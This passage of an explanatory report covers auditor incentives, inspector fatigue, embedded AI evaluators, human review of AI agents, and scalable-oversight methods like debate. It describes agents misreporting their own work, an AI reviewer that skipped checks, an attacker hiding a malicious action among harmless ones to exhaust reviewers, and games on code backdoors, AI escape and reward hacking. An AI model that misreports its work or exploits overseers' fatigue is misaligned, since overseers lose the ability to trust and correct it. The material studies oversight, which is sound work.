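| Particulates just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't depend on the new system attracting more honest firms.

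The new system also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, measured about six months after the last audit visit. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants at least once.

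The new fee was $420 higher than the old average. If auditors report seven pollutants at each of three visits, and false readings fall by the same amount at every visit, the extra money prevents about five false readings per audit, at roughly $85 each, excluding the cost of the rechecks.

### Four changes in one package

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test the changes separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that some would do little alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no rechecks could keep the extra money without doing better work, or accept a bribe. Rechecks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, since they would still need plants to hire them again. An auditor assigned at random but paid 15,000 rupees couldn't afford to do the work.

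The higher fee alone probably didn't make auditors honest. Taking and analyzing the samples properly cost an auditor an estimated 26,000 rupees more than not doing so, while the fee rose by only 21,000. Most of the increase paid for work that auditors had previously skipped.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year. The usual system showed no jump. This is consistent with the bonus making auditors more truthful. But auditors also saw their first-year accuracy scores at that point, and there was a new draw of auditors, either of which could have contributed.

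The rechecks may be the easiest part for a buyer of verification work to copy. But whoever sets the auditor's fee also has to want accurate reports, and a plant owner who wants a clean report has no reason to pay a bonus for accuracy.

### Restaurant visits late in the day

A restaurant doesn't hire its food-safety inspector, so the inspector has no client to lose. Ibanez and Toffel (2017) still found, in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, that the number of violations cited depends on when the visit takes place. Across thousands of inspections by local health departments, inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive visit in a day, and 5.07% fewer when a visit risked keeping them past the end of their usual shift.

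These effects compound, so by the fourth visit of the day an inspector cites about 9% fewer violations than at the first, or 14% fewer if that visit might also run late. If an inspector detects 70% of violations at the first visit, the rate would fall to about 64% in the first case and 60% in the second. Unlike the auditors working 65-hour weeks, these inspectors showed a decline within a normal working day. Each visit is a new task in a new place, so the decline differs from the loss of attention during a long, unbroken watch.

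Ibanez and Toffel attribute the first effect to fatigue, because a strict inspection takes effort. The inspector has to walk through a cold store, wait to watch staff at work, remember the relevant standard and write up the violation. The second could come from wanting to go home, even if the inspector isn't tired.

Differences between establishments could produce the same pattern. Suppose an inspector always notices 60% of violations but visits dirtier restaurants first. If the morning restaurants have five violations each and the afternoon ones have four, the inspector cites an average of 3 in the morning and 2.4 in the afternoon, a drop of 20% without any fatigue. Ibanez and Toffel checked for this in a supplementary analysis and concluded that inspectors were not saving presumably cleaner establishments for later in the day. The most convincing test would be to randomize the order of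 each day's visits, which would balance every difference between restaurants, including unrecorded ones.

Each additional violation at one establishment also raised the number cited at the inspector's next stop by 1.51%, so ten more violations would raise it by about 16%. Inspectors became stricter after visiting a place that had deteriorated since its last inspection, but not more lenient after one that had improved. Ibanez and Toffel think a bad kitchen changes what inspectors expect to find elsewhere. Neighboring restaurants may also share problems, such as a landlord who ignores rats.

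Nobody rechecked these inspections the way the colleges did in Gujarat. The study counts the violations inspectors cited, so it can't show whether an inspector who has just left a filthy kitchen catches more real violations or cites more doubtful ones.

Cutting an inspector's day from four visits to three would raise the average number of citations per visit by only 1.6% and leave a quarter of the establishments without a visit. Changing the order of the visits instead would take almost no extra resources. An inspector who would cite 20 violations at a high-risk restaurant in the morning would cite about 18 there on the fourth visit of the day. Swapping that restaurant with a morning restaurant that has five violations would add almost two citations at the first and lose about half of one at the second.

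### The dispute over decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea in psychology that making one decision after another wears people down and makes their later decisions worse. The best-known evidence is Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's 2011 study of parole rulings by eight judges in Israel. Ibanez and Toffel recount that the judges became more likely to deny parole as they made more rulings, and that a food break reduced the effect. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then recovered after the break.

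Judges became harsher when tired and inspectors became more lenient, which fits the idea that tired people choose whatever takes less effort. Denying parole and overlooking a dirty shelf both leave things as they are. In patent examination, where approval is the default, tiredness would more likely lead to a grant.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard disputed the parole result in the same year because the cases were not heard in random order. The board tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner raised another possibility. Favorable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would end their sessions with more refusals,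 even if they weren't tired. His simulations suggested that the original study had overestimated the effect.

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson et al., 2025) reports a much larger test, using records from a telephone line where Swedish health workers judge how urgently callers need care. If making decisions wore the workers down, they should have fallen back on their usual answers or rated more cases as urgent, but the data consistently favored no effect.

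The Swedish result makes a large, general effect of repeated decisions unlikely, but it doesn't contradict a 3% decline per restaurant visit. A health worker on the phone has to reach a judgment on every call, whereas an inspector can skip part of the search without anyone noticing. Ibanez and Toffel cite a study by Dai and colleagues in which hospital staff washed their hands less reliably as their shifts went on, and handwashing is also easy to skip unnoticed. Managers of reviewers should therefore worry less about the number of decisions in a day and more about tedious steps that people can skip without leaving a trace.

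### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators desks in their offices, which raises the same question of who pays the auditor. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

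According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment under this arrangement but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. PwC's audit of Samsung Electronics took nearly forty times as many hours, though it covered far more.

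Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions, and that it used this right heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers know if they are relying on evidence they can't check.

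An earlier agreement had stricter written terms. It let Anthropic block the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), yet Anthropic redacted nothing. That review relied only on an internal report, and a company will want to remove more when evaluators have seen more of its secrets.

OpenAI announced its own program a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, the safety lab Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms:

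- Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access.
- OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which don't allow OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

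Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the access as much more restrictive than that promise, and Transluce itself says the two aren't comparable.

Refusing payment removes the incentive that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, but evaluators still need the company to let them in. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month one, so OpenAI can end either relationship by not renewing it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued, a month before the October announcement, that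 METR had no authority Anthropic couldn't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away.

Anthropic says it has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge makes it harder for a company to have no evaluator, but a company could honor it and still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, as plants in Gujarat could with their auditors.

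An evaluator that takes no money from the company it evaluates can also afford less. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture therefore has a much larger budget than METR's small team, but also more to lose by upsetting Anthropic. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, and that it is paying directly because neither exists yet.

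A central pool could pay for larger teams without that conflict, and someone other than the AI company could assign the evaluators. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests. But more honest reports might have less effect than they did in Gujarat, where plants knew that the regulator receiving the reports could cut off their electricity.

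## People supervising AI agents

Most of the people who check AI agents are the agents' users rather than outside evaluators. An agent can edit files, run programs or use websites with little help. People usually either approve its actions one at a time or let it finish and then check the result against a record of its steps. Approval can stop a harmful action before it happens, but it interrupts the user constantly. Checking afterwards leaves the user free while the agent works, but it can't prevent mistakes such as deleting the wrong file.

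### Approving one action at a time

In its standard approval mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that people stop paying close attention after enough of these requests. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

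That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But in an Anthropic test reported by the software vendor Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline during a session.

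The testers may have grown tired, or they may have come to expect harmless requests after seeing dozens of them. But even early in a session they missed about five in six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would prevent only a small share of the misses.

Approval is also expensive relative to the number of dangerous commands it blocks. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each takes five seconds to read, and the user's time costs $100 an hour. Each dangerous command blocked then costs about $1,020 at a detection rate of 13.6%, and about $2,780 at 5%. The classifier is more cost-effective unless it also blocks many harmless commands.

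Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests with little scrutiny. That is plausible, but users may also reject a plan just to ask for a better one, so attention may not explain the whole gap.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which uses the classifier, the default for individual and team plans. The company says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Another option is a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools so they can't do damage elsewhere, but someone has to configure it for each new capability.

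### Checking the finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could read the agent's account of each step and look at its screenshots. The final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find a child's price, so it estimated one. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that listed three items added to the cart, when only two had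 been added.

Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three summaries in the second study. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist took almost nine minutes per answer, compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Judging an answer this way is a particular danger with a flowchart.

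For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the redesigned one. Half the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the counts in this table:

| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
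| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught wrong answers 15% faster with the new display, but they caught 54% of them with or without it. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance. People also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The checklist may be the cause, because the researchers based it on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark.

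Detection could well be lower in ordinary use. Many participants checked answers by doing the task themselves in the browser, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

The log of a failed run often contains the evidence a reviewer needs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The typical error entered 18% of the way through, so a reviewer who starts from the final answer may have to trace it back through most of the log. These percentages depend on the annotating model's reading of the logs.

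### How developers oversee coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and agreed on a plan with the agent before it started. They rarely watched it work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

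Most of their checking came at the end. Code they hadn't written took longer to understand, and after each correction they felt they had to review all of it again, because the agent might have changed something else. They used four shortcuts:

- judging the plan and assuming that the agent had followed it
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the code or the agent's summary for anything odd
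- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know themselves

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if their answers matched. As with human annotators, agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes. Not everyone took shortcuts on important code, and one developer read and approved every line.

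These interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined the danger of relying on passed tests by having 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that the automated checks didn't catch. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the defects that had passed the checks, while feeling highly confident.

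Some reviewers ran checks too general to expose the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Measuring reviewers' activity would therefore overstate how well they supervise, since they can spend time testing code without testing the faulty part.

### Checking as an economic choice

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when the stakes were low, or when the system had a good record. One explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Such overreliance can start with a sensible decision, because checking everything takes time and usually finds nothing.

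Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models that decision. If κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, the detection rate after t minutes is

d(t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

Let p be the error rate, r the minutes needed to repair an error caught in review, and c the minutes lost later if the reviewer misses it. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average, which gives

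t* = κ · ln(p / p*), where p* = κ / (c − r)

If the agent's error rate, p, is below p*, checking isn't worth the time. With κ at 5 minutes, r at 10 and c at 600, p* is 0.85%. If 10% of items are wrong, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of the errors and leaves 0.85% of items wrong. If only 2% are wrong, the best time falls to about four minutes, and 0.85% of items still stay wrong. In this model, a better agent saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the agent's error rate drops below 0.85%.

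Reviewers who trust an agent too much lose more time than they save. A reviewer who thinks the error rate is 1% when it is 10% will check each item for 50 seconds and catch only 15% of the errors. That saves about 12 minutes per item but loses about 46 minutes later.

The later work often falls on someone else. If the reviewer does only 60 of the 600 minutes, p* is 10% by the same formula, and the reviewer would have no personal incentive to check an agent that is wrong one time in ten. Reviewers also have to guess the error rate. By the sample-size formula that auditors use, 50 correct results in a row rule out only error rates of about 6% or more, and ruling out rates of 0.85% or more takes 352 correct results in a row.

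The model assumes that each item has at most one important error and that the reviewer sets the checking time in advance, so its exact numbers shouldn't be taken literally. Its general prediction has some experimental support. Lijo cites a 2023 study in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes.

Lijo also reanalyzes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took an average of 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. A third group, given GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, was right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Lijo calculates that GPT-4 was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to fix. The consultants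 may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have had little reason to check carefully because their mistakes in an experiment wouldn't hurt a client.

### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo's own experiment tested an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer, so it provides no direct evidence about people. The model checked short financial briefs that a smaller model drafted about three companies. Some drafts contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up the correct figures line by line, and nine lookups covered a whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours.

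| What the reviewer was told | Reviews with no lookups | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| The true error rate, 30% | 0 of 40 | 12 of 12 |
| A false error rate, 3% | 29 of 40 | 3 of 12 |

When the stated error rate was false, 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewing model missed the error only when it didn't look up a line that exposed it. Telling the model to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

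The reviewer was mostly following the time figures in its instructions. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing only if the error rate exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. If a company configures an AI reviewer this way and enters an outdated error rate, the reviewer could skip most of its checks.

### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

A company that knows the correct error rate still needs to know which items are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical questions, such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a confidence level for each answer, and the researchers calculated what would happen if a person reviewed every answer below a chosen level.

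GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers, but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, to show with adequate statistical confidence that the AI and reviewer together were at least 76% reliable. On 10,000 questions, the difference is 960 reviews.

The reason is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet 5 had more confidence in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where 50% would be chance. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

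reliability = (1 − s) · a + s · h

where s is the share of answers that people review, a the share of unreviewed answers that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end with the right answer. In the test, a was about 84% for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4, so Sonnet 5 could safely leave more answers unreviewed. The risk scores in the Swedish mammogram trial saved radiologists' time in the same way.

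The review percentages also depend on how finely a system grades its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, none of which was a suitable cutoff, so people would have had to review every answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus separated right from wrong answers better than the equally accurate MiniMax M3, but needed almost twice as much review because its nearest usable cutoff sent far more answers to people than the target required.

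No person reviewed these answers. The researchers assumed that h was 90%, which may be optimistic, because the answers an AI system is unsure about are probably hard for people too. GPT-5.4 would miss the target if h fell below 80.5%, while Sonnet 5 would still meet it at 67.7%.

### When more review could let more errors through

READY's calculation assumes that reviewers judge equally well no matter how many cases they get. If they tire, extra cases can make them worse at judging the important ones.

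*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne et al., 2026) describes a system trained to decide which cases to send to a person, taking into account how many that person has already handled. The simulated reviewer's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve, in one example going from 90% to 100% and then falling toward 70%. The system outperformed earlier methods that treat human accuracy as constant, but the tests used simulated people who tired in the way the model assumed.

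Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea to approving an agent's actions. In the simulation, the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action on the nth review is

d(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C))

Turan simulated a reviewer whose accuracy is 100% for the first C reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 hand-labeled actions, many chosen to be difficult, and an AI model scored their risk.

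| Reviews before the reviewer tires (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer actions to the reviewer helps only if the software can identify which ones are likely to be harmless. Suppose that 10 of 100 actions are dangerous, in random order, and that C is 25. A reviewer who sees all 100 will catch between five and six of the dangerous ones. If the software sends only 50 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones, the reviewer will catch about eight. If it picks the 50 at random, the reviewer will catch only about four.

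Both papers assume a fatigue curve rather than fitting one to data from people reviewing agents. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a human study. The decline in Anthropic's test, from 17% to 5%, is consistent with such a curve, but those testers were never close to perfect. The Swedish telephone records showed no decision fatigue, which is a reason not to assume that every reviewer tires this way. The simulations therefore show that extra review could do harm, but a manager can't use them to determine how many cases are too many.

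If reviewers do tire like this, an attacker could exploit their fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with C at 25, a cautious policy sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. A policy that sent only 26% of routine actions to the reviewer blocked every attack until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

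## Scalable oversight proposals and the human time they need

A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time has to look at nearly everything it does. Scalable oversight proposals aim to give people a smaller question to answer and have AI systems or other software do the rest of the checking. How much labor this saves depends on how long the question takes to answer and how often someone has to answer it.

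| Proposal | What a person does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with a human judge | Reads two AI systems' arguments and picks a side | Once per question |
| AI feedback | Writes the grading instructions and tests the AI judge on known answers | Once per setup, then on samples |
| AI critic | Decides which of the critic's objections are right | Once per item reviewed |
| Machine-checked proof | Confirms that the proved statement is the right one | Once per statement |

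### Debate: checking one step in a million

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge who may know much less than either of them. Developers would train the systems to win, which rewards honesty only if a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. Their method is cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe in an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019. It has three stages:

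1. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation.
2. The other, Bob, either accepts the computation or names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge checks that step and ignores the rest.

Suppose Bob names step 700,001, where Alice has combined a 1 and a 0 with the logical operation AND and written 1. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so Alice loses. The judge can safely skip the other steps, because a wrong answer from correct inputs means there is at least one faulty step for Bob to name, and any accusation will fail if every step is right.

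For a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify the step, and the other three bits are the step's two inputs and its result. A computation of 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, needs at most 23 bits, and doubling its length adds one bit.

More generally, debate can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an impractically long time. The number of bits the judge reads grows in proportion to log n, where n is the size of the problem in bits. If the judge's ordinary procedure for deciding the debate would take n³ steps, the judge reads at most 3 · log₂(n) + 3 bits, or 63 bits for a problem of about a million bits. The judge needs at least log₂(n) bits if the answer depends on every part of the problem, because someone who reads k bits can take account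 of at most 2ᵏ positions.

### From bits to hours

The theorem measures how much the judge reads, which doesn't reliably predict how long the judge has to think. A person can check an AND operation in seconds. If the disputed step is whether a medical trial properly handled patients who dropped out, an expert may need a day, and at that rate could settle about 230 disputes a year.

The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Mistakes matter more here than in ordinary review because the whole verdict rests on a single step chosen by a debater. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one correct step in 10,000. In a computation of a million steps, the judge would get about 100 wrong, and a dishonest Bob who can predict these mistakes has to name only one of them. A judge who is right 99.99% of the time could therefore reach the wrong verdict in nearly every such debate.

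Finally, the debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the faulty step. Real AI systems may fail to find it, because one side can sometimes write a long argument whose flaw the other can't locate in any practical amount of time. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution in which Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Say Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a conclusion, because 66 of them do. If most don't, then at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of exposing an error. If Alice had counted only 50 supporting papers, a single error could make her claim false, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. Under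 the proposed rules, Alice loses if she relies on such a narrow margin.

Each claim can rest on further claims. If Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one at each of d levels, the chance of reaching an error that the human judge can see is at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ

With ρ at 4 and five levels, the chance of catching Alice in one run is one in 1,024. By the sample-size formula that auditors use, a 95% chance of catching her takes 3,066 runs, each ending in one human judgment. At five minutes per judgment, that is about 255 hours. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would be impractical, because splitting each claim into 99 at each of five levels produces 9.5 billion claims.

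Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking people. The limit includes the critic's questions as well as the judge's, so an AI critic that could accurately predict people's answers might spare them most of the work, although someone would still have to check the predictions.

### Debates with human judges

Early experiments gave the debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued over hard questions about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. In consultancy, the comparison method, a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories, but with AI debaters.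 *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also used AI debaters, but asked members of the public about technologies such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs.

| Study | Debaters | Right before any argument | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | – | 74% | 84% |
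| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | AI models | 51% (consultancy group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour but took 0.05 points off a judge's score for each extra round. A judge who was 80% sure would gain from another round only if it was likely to raise their confidence to about 82 or 83%. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, and debates were about two-thirds as long as consultancies. A third of the judges' mistakes came from stopping too soon. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. The theorem's assumption that the honest side finds the flaw therefore failed fairly often, even when experienced human debaters were arguing about a short story.

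The judges in the 2024 study read transcripts of at most 900 words instead of stories of roughly 5,000. They were 88% accurate, close to the 89% that people had achieved with the full text. This is the best evidence that debate can save a judge's reading time, though it took over 1,000 hours of annotators' work to collect, and only 21 of the 30 recruits did well enough in training to take part. The saving may also be specific to tasks where the judge can't see the text and a debater can win by quoting the right passage, unlike code review, where a reviewer can usually see all of the AI-written code and still not know whether it works.

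The 2026 results are much weaker. Debate significantly improved people's answers, but only 53 of 92 ended up right, which isn't clearly better than chance. People who began with a false belief about the technology improved most, from 20% to 44%. Participants had to promise not to look anything up, although a few minutes of searching would probably have answered many of the questions.

Judges in the debate condition earned an average of £16.93 an hour. If each debate took ten minutes, a judgment cost £2.82 and each additional right answer cost about £17. Weighting the votes of three judges by their confidence raised accuracy to 65%, at three times the cost. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not add to accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right three-quarters of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

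Even a high score may be weak evidence of good oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a judge who believes whatever an AI system chooses to argue. In their test on school arithmetic, a model chose the right side more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score over 90% without checking anything. They propose comparing how strongly a judge believes an AI system when it argues for the truth and when it argues for a falsehood. Debate did best by this measure, but their test had only 100 questions and used a small AI model as the judge.

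### Debates with AI judges

Replacing the human judge with a model removes most of the labor from debate. According to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and ordinary AI judges did about as well. AI judges given human personas were right 78.5% of the time.

In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the effect of debate varied a lot by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume that debate will help its own AI judge, and needs to test it on questions with known answers.

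Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examined what happens when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They used AI models on both sides of four games and rated the models by the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_S − E_O)/400))

where E_S is the rating of the system under oversight and E_O that of its overseer. They then calculated how well a chain of oversight would work, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which in turn checks a still stronger one. Every link has to hold, so three links that each succeed 80% of the time give only a 51% chance overall.

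| Game | Chance of successful oversight at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI system's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger systems. Debate did well because better judges won more often, while better debaters were no harder to judge. With backdoors the reverse was true, mainly because stronger models more often wrote one that worked. Many of those backdoors would have been obvious to a person, so the 10% may be too pessimistic for code that people also read. The games are also only rough models of real oversight, and nobody knows how a human reviewer would rate on the same scale. But even the figure for debate is far too low for a company to rely on debate alone.

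### AI feedback in training

Human judgment is most obviously too expensive in training, where grading a million answers at one minute each would take people about 16,700 hours, or more than eight working years. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model grades the answers instead, following instructions that people have written.

The danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to please the judge without doing the task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate prevents it. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the share of favorable votes was the reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received more reward when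 the judge rejected the answer. No person judged the answers, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

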